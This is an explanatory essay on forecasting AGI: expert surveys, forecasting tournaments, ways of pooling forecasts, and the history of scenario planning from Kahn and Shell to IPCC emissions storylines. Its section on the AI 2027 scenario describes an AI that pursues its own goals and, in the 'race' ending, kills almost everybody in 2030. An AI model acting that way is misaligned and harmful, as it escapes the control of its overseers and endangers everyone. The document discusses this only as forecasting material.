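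The 90% ranges from the trend lines contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by the Italian climate research centre CMCC, adds that the trend lines' medians were also closer to the truth for five of the six technologies. Both methods' medians were too high for five of the six. The technologies shared the same decade and many of the same climate policies, so their errors probably had common causes, and the six results are weaker evidence than six independent tests would be.

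Broader evidence supports using trend lines. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies by giving each formula only the early data and comparing its predictions with what followed. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Trend lines therefore seem a good default, though the wind results show that they can be far off when a market changes.

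Experts also sometimes overestimate how fast a technology will progress. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts on many topics, including climate technology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the machines removed about 10,000. Moving these forecasts earlier to correct for past underestimates of wind and solar would have made them less accurate.

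Researchers may get better forecasts from experts by asking about a technology's characteristics instead of asking for the final figure. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation has to be customised. Researchers then convert those ratings into a rate of cost decline using data on other technologies. In a check against wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. No similar method is possible yet for AGI because there are no earlier cases to base the conversion on.

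### What AI researchers expected in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. They reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which was published in a journal in 2025. For each milestone, respondents gave three years, each with the probability that the milestone would be reached by then. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

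In the 2023 survey, the average forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, if science continued without major disruption. A 2022 survey of 738 researchers had put the date at 2060, which was only one year different from the 2016 result. The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on the answers. Most of the 13-year shift, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, therefore probably reflects researchers changing their minds.

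Other respondents, asked about occupations, gave a 50% chance that by 2116 machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The previous year's respondents gave a date of 2164. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

The two dates, 69 years apart, are very hard to reconcile. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Anyone who gives machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047 should give them at least about a 50% chance of doing every occupation by then. Yet the average curve for occupations does not reach even 20% until 2051, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). The researchers put the questions to random subsets of respondents, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves, but random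 groups that large should not differ so much.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, which also appeared in 2016 and 2022. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would not suffer a major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and the surgeon question may have made respondents think of physical work. Some respondents may also have considered adoption despite the instructions. If so, part of the gap reflects the delay between capability and deployment, but the survey can't show how large that part is.

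Another difference in wording changed the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and the other half gave the probability that it would be reached by a given year. For the tasks question, people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, and people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. This gap is larger than the shift in opinion between 2022 and 2023, but it doesn't explain that shift, because both surveys combined the two wordings, and even 34 years was less than the 37 in the 2022 survey.

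A forecaster of employment in 2060 would get very different results from the two headline dates. By then, society has probably had more than a decade to use the machines if the 2047 date is used, but they are probably still decades away if the 2116 date is used. Adamczewski found that other writers quote the date for tasks, 2047, far more often. He combined the answers to both questions and put the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. These figures summarize what the respondents said better than either date does, but the answers were inconsistent, so the figures don't represent a settled opinion.

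Survey respondents thought it would take 27 years, until about 2050, before AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In a further survey in December 2024, the median answer was about 2054. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

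Newer panels still give distant dates for AGI. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals on nearly all the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected this in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

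Those dates are conditional. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, panellists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists (the median was 80%), and then gave a date assuming that this happens. A 50% conditional chance by 2050 is therefore a 40% chance overall. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), around 2057 if probability rises evenly between the published dates. This figure is rough because it treats two medians as if they came from one person.

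The same panellists also forecast AI's progress on software tasks by the end of 2026. At the time, AI was 80% reliable on tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is a reason to doubt that the panel gave early dates enough probability, although a forecaster can underestimate progress over the next eight months and still be right about 2050.

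### Forecasts that have come due

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Nobody can check a predicted date for AGI until AGI arrives or the date passes, but researchers can now compare forecasts of nearer events with what happened.

The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, 38 of which have answers. Four of the 38 were about how well AI would perform on tests. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the actual result.

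| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are not independent, because faster progress in language models raises all four scores. A forecaster who was wrong about the pace would therefore be wrong on all four. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply odds of about 32,000 to one against all four occurring, and the experts' figures about 500 to one. The experts were clearly closer to the truth on AI, though the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

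Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. The rules would also have missed any abrupt change.

A different group was much more accurate at forecasting benchmarks a year ahead. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast several measures of AI for the end of the year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

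| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
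| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the top score to 24% and the organisers then updated the figures they showed to respondents. The respondents were also unusual, in that most came through the social media posts and newsletter of the AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half expected machines that could do every task by 2030. People who followed AI closely and expected rapid progress were likely to forecast well in a year when AI did improve quickly.

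But within that group, people who expected such machines later were slightly more accurate than people who expected them by 2030, though the difference was not statistically significant. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about AGI, because one of them thinks benchmarks are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work. A good forecasting record over one year is therefore not enough to tell which of them is right about the date.

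Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reviewed forecasts made over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when a leader promised something within six months, readers would have done well to expect it in six to 18 months.

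The review includes Todd's own forecasts. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd made five formal forecasts. Three results fell, or seemed likely to fall, within Todd's intervals, and the other two were far above them. Five forecasts are too few to measure calibration, but both misses were underestimates, and most other forecasters also guessed too low.

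Todd traces these errors to two causes. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the slower one before it. They would have been sensible averages of two possible futures, but the faster one happened. Todd also misread how scores rise. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb quickly after years of seeming stuck.

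The ranking of groups depends on the period that Todd chose. A forecaster who always predicts fast progress will be more accurate than others whenever progress is fast, as the optimistic wind experts were, but would have been the least accurate on hydrogen. Company leaders also have products to sell and some control over whether their predictions come true. Their record over 18 months is a good reason to stop dismissing what they say about the next year, but a rule for interpreting their six-month promises may not work for their predictions about AGI.

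### From capabilities to effects

Most of this evidence concerns what AI can do, but forecasting AGI's effects also requires judging what society will do with it. The 421 forecasters' results suggest that the two skills differ. Their typical error on the five benchmarks was modest, but they expected about half the revenue the companies earned and three times as much public concern as Americans reported.

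The same people had predicted fairly well how good AI would become, so misjudging its capabilities doesn't fully explain their revenue error. Many of them assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even a tripling from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Some respondents also expected job losses and safety worries to push the figure for public concern above 5%, but it barely moved. They underestimated one effect of AI and overestimated another in the same year, so no single adjustment to the assumed pace of AI would have corrected both.

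The forecasters also had mixed results on risk. OpenAI rated its models for several kinds of risk, and the median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, which it did. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and similar weapons would rise from medium to high, which also happened. According to Epoch AI, many had doubted that AI could give useful help to people without expert training.

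Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. This is weak evidence of skill, because anyone who predicted no change would have scored just as well. Predicting when such effects will begin is harder, and no one's forecast of that has been proved right or wrong yet.

The tournament allows a more direct comparison of short-term accuracy with beliefs about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so people who predicted the near future well were about as likely as others to think AI very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all. If they had tended to agree about the danger, that would have been a reason to trust their view. Without that agreement, readers can't yet use short-term scores to decide whose long-term forecast to believe. Skill may still carry over to long-term forecasts, but there are no results yet to check them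 against.

Forecasters of effects also have fewer chances to learn. Benchmark results come out every few months, and Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 after seeing a few. Effects on growth take years to appear, and a recession or a war can hide them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports another round of the institute's panel, in which the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that rich economies would be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. Nobody can score that forecast if AI doesn't progress rapidly, and even if it does, slower growth wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

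The wind experts of 2015 had much better information than any AGI forecaster has. They knew the industry, had decades of price data, and correctly identified the main cause of future savings, yet the outcome five years later still fell outside their ranges. An economist predicting AGI's effect on wages has no earlier case to learn from. Forecasters therefore have reason to make conditional forecasts of effects wider than capability forecasts, but the evidence doesn't show how much wider.

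### Pooling forecasts

Combining several people's forecasts usually makes them more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the medians of all participants' forecasts scored better than a typical participant by about one standard deviation of the participants' scores. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the extrapolated trend.

The median of a group's forecasts can be a good single estimate and still hide how much the group disagrees. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports wide disagreement in the first rounds of the institute's panel. The top quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the bottom quarter gave 30%. The top quarter also expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 50% of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected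 10%. A health ministry would probably plan differently for 50% than for 10%, and a figure in the middle would not be close to either.

The worst way to combine forecasts of AGI's arrival date is to average the forecasters' medians. Suppose, with invented figures, that one forecaster is sure AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is sure it will arrive in 2060. The average of their medians is 2045, a year both rule out. Under the usual assumption of 5% extra growth a year after AGI arrives, arrival in 2045 would mean no gain in output by 2040. If a planner instead gives the two forecasters equal weight, there is a 50% chance that output in 2040 is 65% higher and a 50% chance that it is unchanged, for a mean gain of 32%.

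Grace and colleagues pooled respondents' whole distributions by averaging their probabilities for each date, which keeps both early and late opinions in the result. For the tasks question, the average probability is 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110. For the occupations question, it does not reach 80% until 2843, because some respondents thought full automation very unlikely at any date.

Adamczewski instead used the median probability for each year, mainly because it gives the same answer as the median year for each probability. He had very low confidence that this was an improvement. The median always produced a narrower distribution than the mean, and on occupations it hid a split among respondents. For 2080 and 2100, many gave probabilities near zero and many others gave probabilities near 100%, so a median near the middle would represent almost none of them.

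Another common method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. The larger drop makes sense if the second person has good grounds for such confidence, but experts are so often overprecise that a planner should be slow to assume this. Adamczewski could not use the method on the survey because many of the fitted curves gave probabilities so close to zero or 100% that a single one would have determined the result.

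He recommends publishing the spread of individual answers along with the pooled result, and advises against reducing the survey to a single median year. For full automation by 2048, the median probability was 20%, but the middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

Averaging distributions has problems of its own. Differences in definition still add spread, and the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations shows how much. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* also points out that a group's average forecast may shift only because different people are forecasting.

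Surveying the same people each time avoids that problem. In 2025 and again in 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters on the institute's panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Silver's scale, where 8 is a technology of the century and 9 a technology of the millennium. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Although both averages rose, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier rating and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

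A forecaster can preserve experts' disagreement about when AGI will arrive by calculating the outcome separately for each expert's distribution of dates and pooling only the results. If the forecaster assumes the same effects for a given arrival date in every calculation, the weighted average outcome is the same as with a pooled distribution. But the separate results also show which experts' dates lead to mass unemployment by 2040 and which lead to almost no change. The forecaster can also combine each expert's dates with that expert's own view of what AGI would do.

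## Scenarios and whether to give them probabilities

Experts who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive can still agree on a few futures worth preparing for. A scenario describes one such future and usually explains how the world gets there. Unlike a forecast, which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, a scenario may come without a probability.

A scenario is like a single run of a simulation, since both follow one path from the present. But a computer draws each run's inputs at random from stated distributions, so the share of runs that reach a result estimates its probability. If 3,000 of 10,000 runs reach AGI by 2030, the model's estimate is 30%. Authors choose scenarios because they are instructive, so if one scenario in a set of three has AGI by 2030, that doesn't mean its probability is one in three.

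### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, began writing scenarios in the 1950s to work out how a nuclear war might start, spread and end. No two nuclear powers had fought such a war, so he had no record to estimate probabilities from. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as invented sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points.

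Pierre Wack, a French planner at the oil company Shell, made the method famous in business. Western demand for oil was rising in the early 1970s, and Wack's team noticed that some producing countries already earned more than they could usefully spend, which gave them a reason to leave oil in the ground. In 1972 the team showed Shell's managers scenarios in which the price jumped. It also listed what would have to happen for oil to stay cheap and plentiful, as Shell's usual forecasts assumed, and argued that this would take several miracles. In October 1973 Arab producers cut their output, and by January the price had roughly quadrupled.

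Wack separated what was already bound to happen from what was still open. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, people downstream can expect a flood within days. Wack thought every scenario in a good set should include the flood, and that the scenarios should differ in what is still open. He had little respect for scenarios that only change one number. *Global-Change Scenarios* (Parson, Burkett and colleagues, 2006), a report for the US government's climate research programme, quotes him calling them "quantification of a clearly recognized uncertainty". By that standard, "AGI in 2030", "AGI in 2040" and "AGI in 2050" are barely scenarios, because everybody already knows that the date is uncertain.

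Little evidence supports admirers' claim that Wack's work helped Shell respond faster than its rivals and become one of the strongest oil companies. Much of the story comes from people who worked on the scenarios, and nobody knows how Shell would have done without them. Managers also had other warnings, because producers had been winning higher prices since 1971. Wack himself found it harder to change how managers saw the world than to write the scenarios.

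### Why detail persuades

Every uncertain detail added to a story makes it less probable, but readers often find the longer story more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested for this error, called the conjunction fallacy, among 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

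The longer version is a special case of the shorter one, so it cannot be more probable, yet the forecasters rated it more than three times as likely. No individual was inconsistent, because each saw only one version. Those who saw the shorter version may not have thought of Poland, and their estimate may have been too low. A scenario can therefore help readers notice a cause they had missed. But a good story about an unlikely cause also makes readers more confident, and they can't easily tell whether a scenario has improved their estimate or inflated it.

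Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible. When the question asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did. A reader of an AI scenario could likewise imagine 100 futures in which AI automates coding by 2028 and estimate in how many of them a foreign government also steals the leading model.

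### Imagining more futures

Reading several scenarios instead of one may not solve the problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this with specialists on Canada and on Japan, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The specialists gave probabilities to a set of possible futures for the country they studied, such as Quebec leaving Canada or staying in it, before and after imagining in detail how the different futures could come about.

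The futures covered every possibility and could not overlap, so their probabilities should have added up to 1. After the exercise they added up to more than 1, because the experts raised the probability of each future they had imagined and did not lower the others enough. Their forecasts also became less accurate, since most of the dramatic changes they had imagined never happened. The forecasts that suffered most came from open-minded experts who draw on many theories, whom Tetlock called foxes. These experts were otherwise the better forecasters.

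Tversky and Derek Koehler had measured a similar effect in 1994 with questions about causes of death. Students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had natural causes. When other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. For unnatural causes, splitting the category raised the total from 32% to 53%. About nine in ten deaths are natural, so splitting made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

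Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100% removes the inconsistency but not the bias. In an invented example, a panel gives a 40% chance to AGI arriving before 2035 and a 60% chance to it arriving later or never. An organiser then describes three routes to early AGI, and the panel gives each one 20%, which brings the total to 120%. Dividing by 1.2 gives early AGI a 50% chance, up from 40%, only because the organiser described more early scenarios and not because the panel has new evidence.

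### What *AI 2027* gained and lost by being specific

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, follows one detailed path and then splits into two endings. AI comes close to automating coding in early 2027, and China steals the leading company's model. AI research speeds up, and there are signs that the AI is pursuing its own goals. A committee of officials and company staff then votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue, and AI kills almost everybody in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design, which works.

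Kokotajlo and colleagues prepared with about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story period by period until it ended, then scrapped it and wrote it again. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, and they were not recommending anything.

That goal conflicts with telling a detailed story. Eli Lifland, a co-author, told AXRP that the team tried to choose the most likely course for main points such as the date and the government's involvement, then filled in details that were each improbable. For example, the story had to give the AI particular goals, which Lifland recalled the team considered perhaps 10% or 20% likely. If so, the story as written had at most a 20% chance, even if everything else in it was certain.

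Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have produced a realistic story either. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely event would leave it out every month. But over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, the chance that it happens at least once is 60% (1 − 0.97³⁰). Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few such events, though each one would have given critics something to mock.

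The second ending helped show how things could go well. The team also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. But two endings given similar prominence can seem equally likely, and the team thought the race ending was more likely.

Being specific helped the project attract far more attention than its authors expected, and Lifland thinks it gave newcomers to AI safety a clearer picture of the danger than they would otherwise have had. It also let other people check the project against events, as they could with Kokotajlo's August 2021 story. That story got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, it anticipated broad American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. It earned credit for these predictions because they were specific enough to have been wrong.

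The year in the title of *AI 2027* caused most of the trouble. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began, but by publication it was 2028, and most of the team expected a later date. Scott Alexander, another co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one in five chance that AI develops at least that fast.

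Newspapers then reported the story as a confident prediction and later reported that its lead author had changed his mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists mistakes in the coverage. Several articles exaggerated the delay by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years if 2028 means the middle of the year. Measured from the middle of 2027, the change looks like three and a half years.

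The journalists had some excuse for treating the title as a forecast rather than one possibility among many. In an interview in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo predicted AI "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", and few readers of that prediction would have read the title differently.

Lifland was more disappointed by the lack of rival scenarios. *AI 2027* offered thousands of dollars in prizes for them, but few of the entries excited the team. Most readers had only the one scenario and argued about when it would happen, whereas Wack's managers had several and had to ask what separated one from another.

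### The argument over emissions scenarios

Climate researchers had already argued about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions, which six modelling teams had built around four storylines about how society might develop. It described the scenarios as equally valid and gave none a probability. Climate scientists used them to project warming of 1.4–5.8°C over the century, while the top of the previous range had been 3.5°C. According to the IPCC (2007), the higher figure caused controversy, partly because it depended on combinations that seemed unlikely, such as rapid growth in both population and income per person.

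The climatologist Stephen Schneider, who had drawn the first cascade of uncertainty, argued in 2001 that if scenarios came without probabilities, users would pick among them arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. That same year, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper gave 35 of the scenarios equal weight and calculated a 90% range for warming of 1.7–4.9°C.

Even with equal weights, a scenario's probability depends on how the author divided up the future. The four storylines produced six groups of scenarios, because one storyline, A1, has three versions with different energy technologies. A1 has a 25% chance if the four storylines are equally likely, and 50% if the six groups are. The A1 version with heavy use of fossil fuels has a one in twelve chance if storylines are weighted equally (and A1's versions share its weight equally), and one in six if groups are. The choice between these methods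 could therefore double a planner's estimate of the chance of extreme warming.

Grubler and Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, rejected Schneider's remedy in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than try to guess which is most likely. Their argument rests on several premises, some stronger than others.

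One argument against giving scenarios probabilities is that nobody can calculate an objective probability for a social trend in 2080. The IPCC assessment's lead authors agreed unanimously that no method for a 100-year forecast was accepted widely enough to pass review. That was a good reason for the IPCC not to publish a number as settled science, but it is a weaker reason for nobody to offer one, because every probability about the future includes some judgement, as Parson and colleagues point out. Scenario writers also make such judgements without stating them. When they call a scenario "internally consistent" because the economy and energy use both grow quickly in it, they are usually claiming that the two are more likely to occur together than apart.

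Taken literally, a single scenario has no meaningful probability, because the future can differ from it in endless ways and the chance of an exact match is practically zero. But a scenario can also stand for a cluster of similar futures, and people can judge one cluster more likely than another, a point the IPCC credits to Dessai and Hulme's *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (2004). For example, the chance of *AI 2027* happening as written is negligible, but a forecaster can give a probability to the cluster of futures in which AI automates its own research before 2028 and governments fail to slow it.

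Schneider's side also relies on a doubtful premise, that experts' probabilities would be better than the ones users make up. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues object in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004) that experts routinely underestimate uncertainty and that decision-makers tend to believe whichever expert's numbers suit their values. A published distribution can then lead planners to concentrate on too few futures. The record of wind and AI forecasts supports the first objection. But users who make up their own probabilities are prone to the same biases, and they usually don't record their assumptions, so nobody can correct them.

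Lempert and colleagues also warn that people mistake any probability distribution for a fact about the world. They still accept probabilities as a way to organise an argument. For example, an analyst can say that one policy beats another if the chance of high climate sensitivity is above a certain level, without claiming to know that chance. This seems the right way to use a number that rests mainly on judgement, though it is harder for readers to follow than a single percentage.

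### Human choices as chance

The strongest objection to giving scenarios probabilities is that some outcomes depend on the choices of the people the scenarios are meant to inform. Emissions in 2100, for example, depend on what governments decide. An analyst who tells a government that there is a 30% chance of strict climate policy is treating the government's own decision as a chance event.

Parson and colleagues say that whether to give scenarios probabilities depends on who is using them. A port manager cannot affect the world's emissions, so she can reasonably give probabilities to other people's climate policies, just as she would to storms. Climate treaty negotiators are choosing those policies, so they need to see what would happen under each choice, including doing nothing. If their scenarios already assumed strict policy, they would see little warming and might conclude that strict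 policy was unnecessary.

The same mistake is easy to make with AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives a low probability of catastrophe because she expects governments to regulate AI strictly. A minister who cites that probability as a reason not to regulate contradicts the assumption behind it. A small company planning its hiring could use the same forecast without contradiction, because it has no say in the regulations.

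Forecasts can also change what they predict, which is called reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law as an example. Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of progress in computer chips became a target for the whole industry, because every firm expected to fall behind if it missed the schedule. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of early AGI may likewise attract money and talent that bring AGI earlier. They may also alarm governments into slowing its development, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

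When a government responds to a forecast, there can be no probability that is still accurate once published. In a hypothetical case, a catastrophe has a 30% chance if the government does nothing and a 5% chance if it acts, and it will act only if the published risk is at least 20%. If a forecaster publishes 20% or more, the government acts and the true risk is 5%. If she publishes a lower figure, it does nothing and the true risk is 30%.

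If people respond gradually to a published risk estimate, there can be an estimate that remains correct after they respond. Suppose the true risk of a catastrophe starts at 30%, and each percentage point in the published estimate prompts enough caution to lower the true risk by half a point. Publishing an estimate of 20% then makes the true risk 20% (30 − 0.5 × 20). The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it, as long as their reactions don't change abruptly as the forecast changes. To find the correct estimate, the forecaster would have to know how people will react, which may be harder to predict than the catastrophe.

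Conditional forecasts avoid most of the difficulty. "30% if the government does nothing, 5% if it acts" stays true whichever the government chooses. It is also useful to the minister, which a blended figure would not be. Dessai and Hulme, who thought human reactions largely impossible to predict, saw promise in combining conditional probabilities with scenarios. *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008) did this for the IPCC's storylines by estimating probabilities for emissions within each one. A user can then treat the storylines as choices or assign them her own probabilities, and in either case she has a distribution for emissions within each.

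### How recent AI exercises choose

Sarma and colleagues agree more with Kahn than with Schneider. They advise planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to optimise around a single figure. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is, and they think planning for AGI should work similarly. They recommend that planners look for plausible futures that would matter a great deal and have had too little preparation.

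Calling a scenario "plausible" is a coarse judgement about its probability. That may be enough for an agency to decide whether to have a plan at all, but it does not help the agency divide a fixed budget between a plan for AGI in 2028 and one for AGI in 2045. Sarma and colleagues partly address this problem by asking for conditional forecasts. They observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help decision-makers judge whether their own actions would change that chance.

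*Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes four scenarios for AI's capabilities, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It treats all four as plausible without giving them probabilities, which suits an organisation whose members would struggle to agree on the numbers. But a reader may give each scenario a probability of a quarter, just as Wigley and Raper gave every emissions scenario the same weight. If the OECD had merged the stalling and slowing scenarios, the same reader would give acceleration a probability of a third.

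The Threshold 2030 conference used scenarios and forecasts separately. In October 2024, 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters met in Boston and considered three levels of AI in 2030. These ranged from an improved version of 2024's language models to AI that outperformed people at all cognitive work. Participants had to accept each level as given and describe the society that would result. For the highest level, their projections reached 40% unemployment, with governments paying everyone a basic income.

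The organisers then asked participants what they actually expected for 2030. The forecasts were mild: 9% fewer programmers, 6% more physicians and a rise of about 2% in global unemployment. These forecasts can be consistent with the earlier answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a participant gives the most powerful AI a 20% chance, expects 40% unemployment if it arrives, and expects 5% otherwise. Her median forecast is 5%, the same as if she had ruled that scenario out, while her mean is 12%. The conference therefore drew out beliefs that a question about the most likely outcome would have missed. Without a probability for each scenario, though, nobody can tell whether participants thought the third one was remote or just less likely than not.

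Karger and colleagues asked economists how likely each scenario was and what they would forecast if it happened, while Korinek and colleagues did not assign probabilities to their three economic scenarios. A recommendation such as AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* does not need a probability, because its purpose is to get readers to make the recommended outcome more likely, not to forecast it.

### A grid with the date on one axis

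Scenario planners often choose the two most important uncertainties, give each two values, and write a story for each of the four combinations. For AGI, one of these uncertainties is usually its arrival date. In this invented grid, the other is how long firms take to adopt AGI, and each cell shows the year when large effects on employment begin.

| | Adoption takes 2 years | Adoption takes 15 years |
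|---|---|---|
| **AGI arrives in 2028** | 2030 | 2043 |
| **AGI arrives in 2040** | 2042 | 2055 |

The grid shows, as a list of dates would not, that early AGI with slow adoption affects jobs at almost the same time as late AGI with quick adoption. A labour ministry could prepare for both with much the same plan, but a security agency would need different plans because dangerously capable AI exists for 12 years longer in the first case. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find a world like the first especially worrying, where AI improves quickly inside laboratories while the economy hardly changes, because outsiders would have little idea how capable it had become.

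The four cells may have very different probabilities, which the grid does not show. If both dates are equally likely, both speeds of adoption are equally likely, and date and speed are independent, each cell has a 25% chance. Suppose instead that the dates are still equally likely, but quick adoption has an 80% chance if AGI arrives early and a 20% chance if it arrives late, perhaps because a booming industry builds AGI sooner and also markets it more aggressively. The top left and bottom right cells then have a 40% chance each, and the other two have 10% each. The chance of large effects before 2035 rises from 25% to 40%, and the chance that they begin in the early 2040s falls from 50% to 20%.

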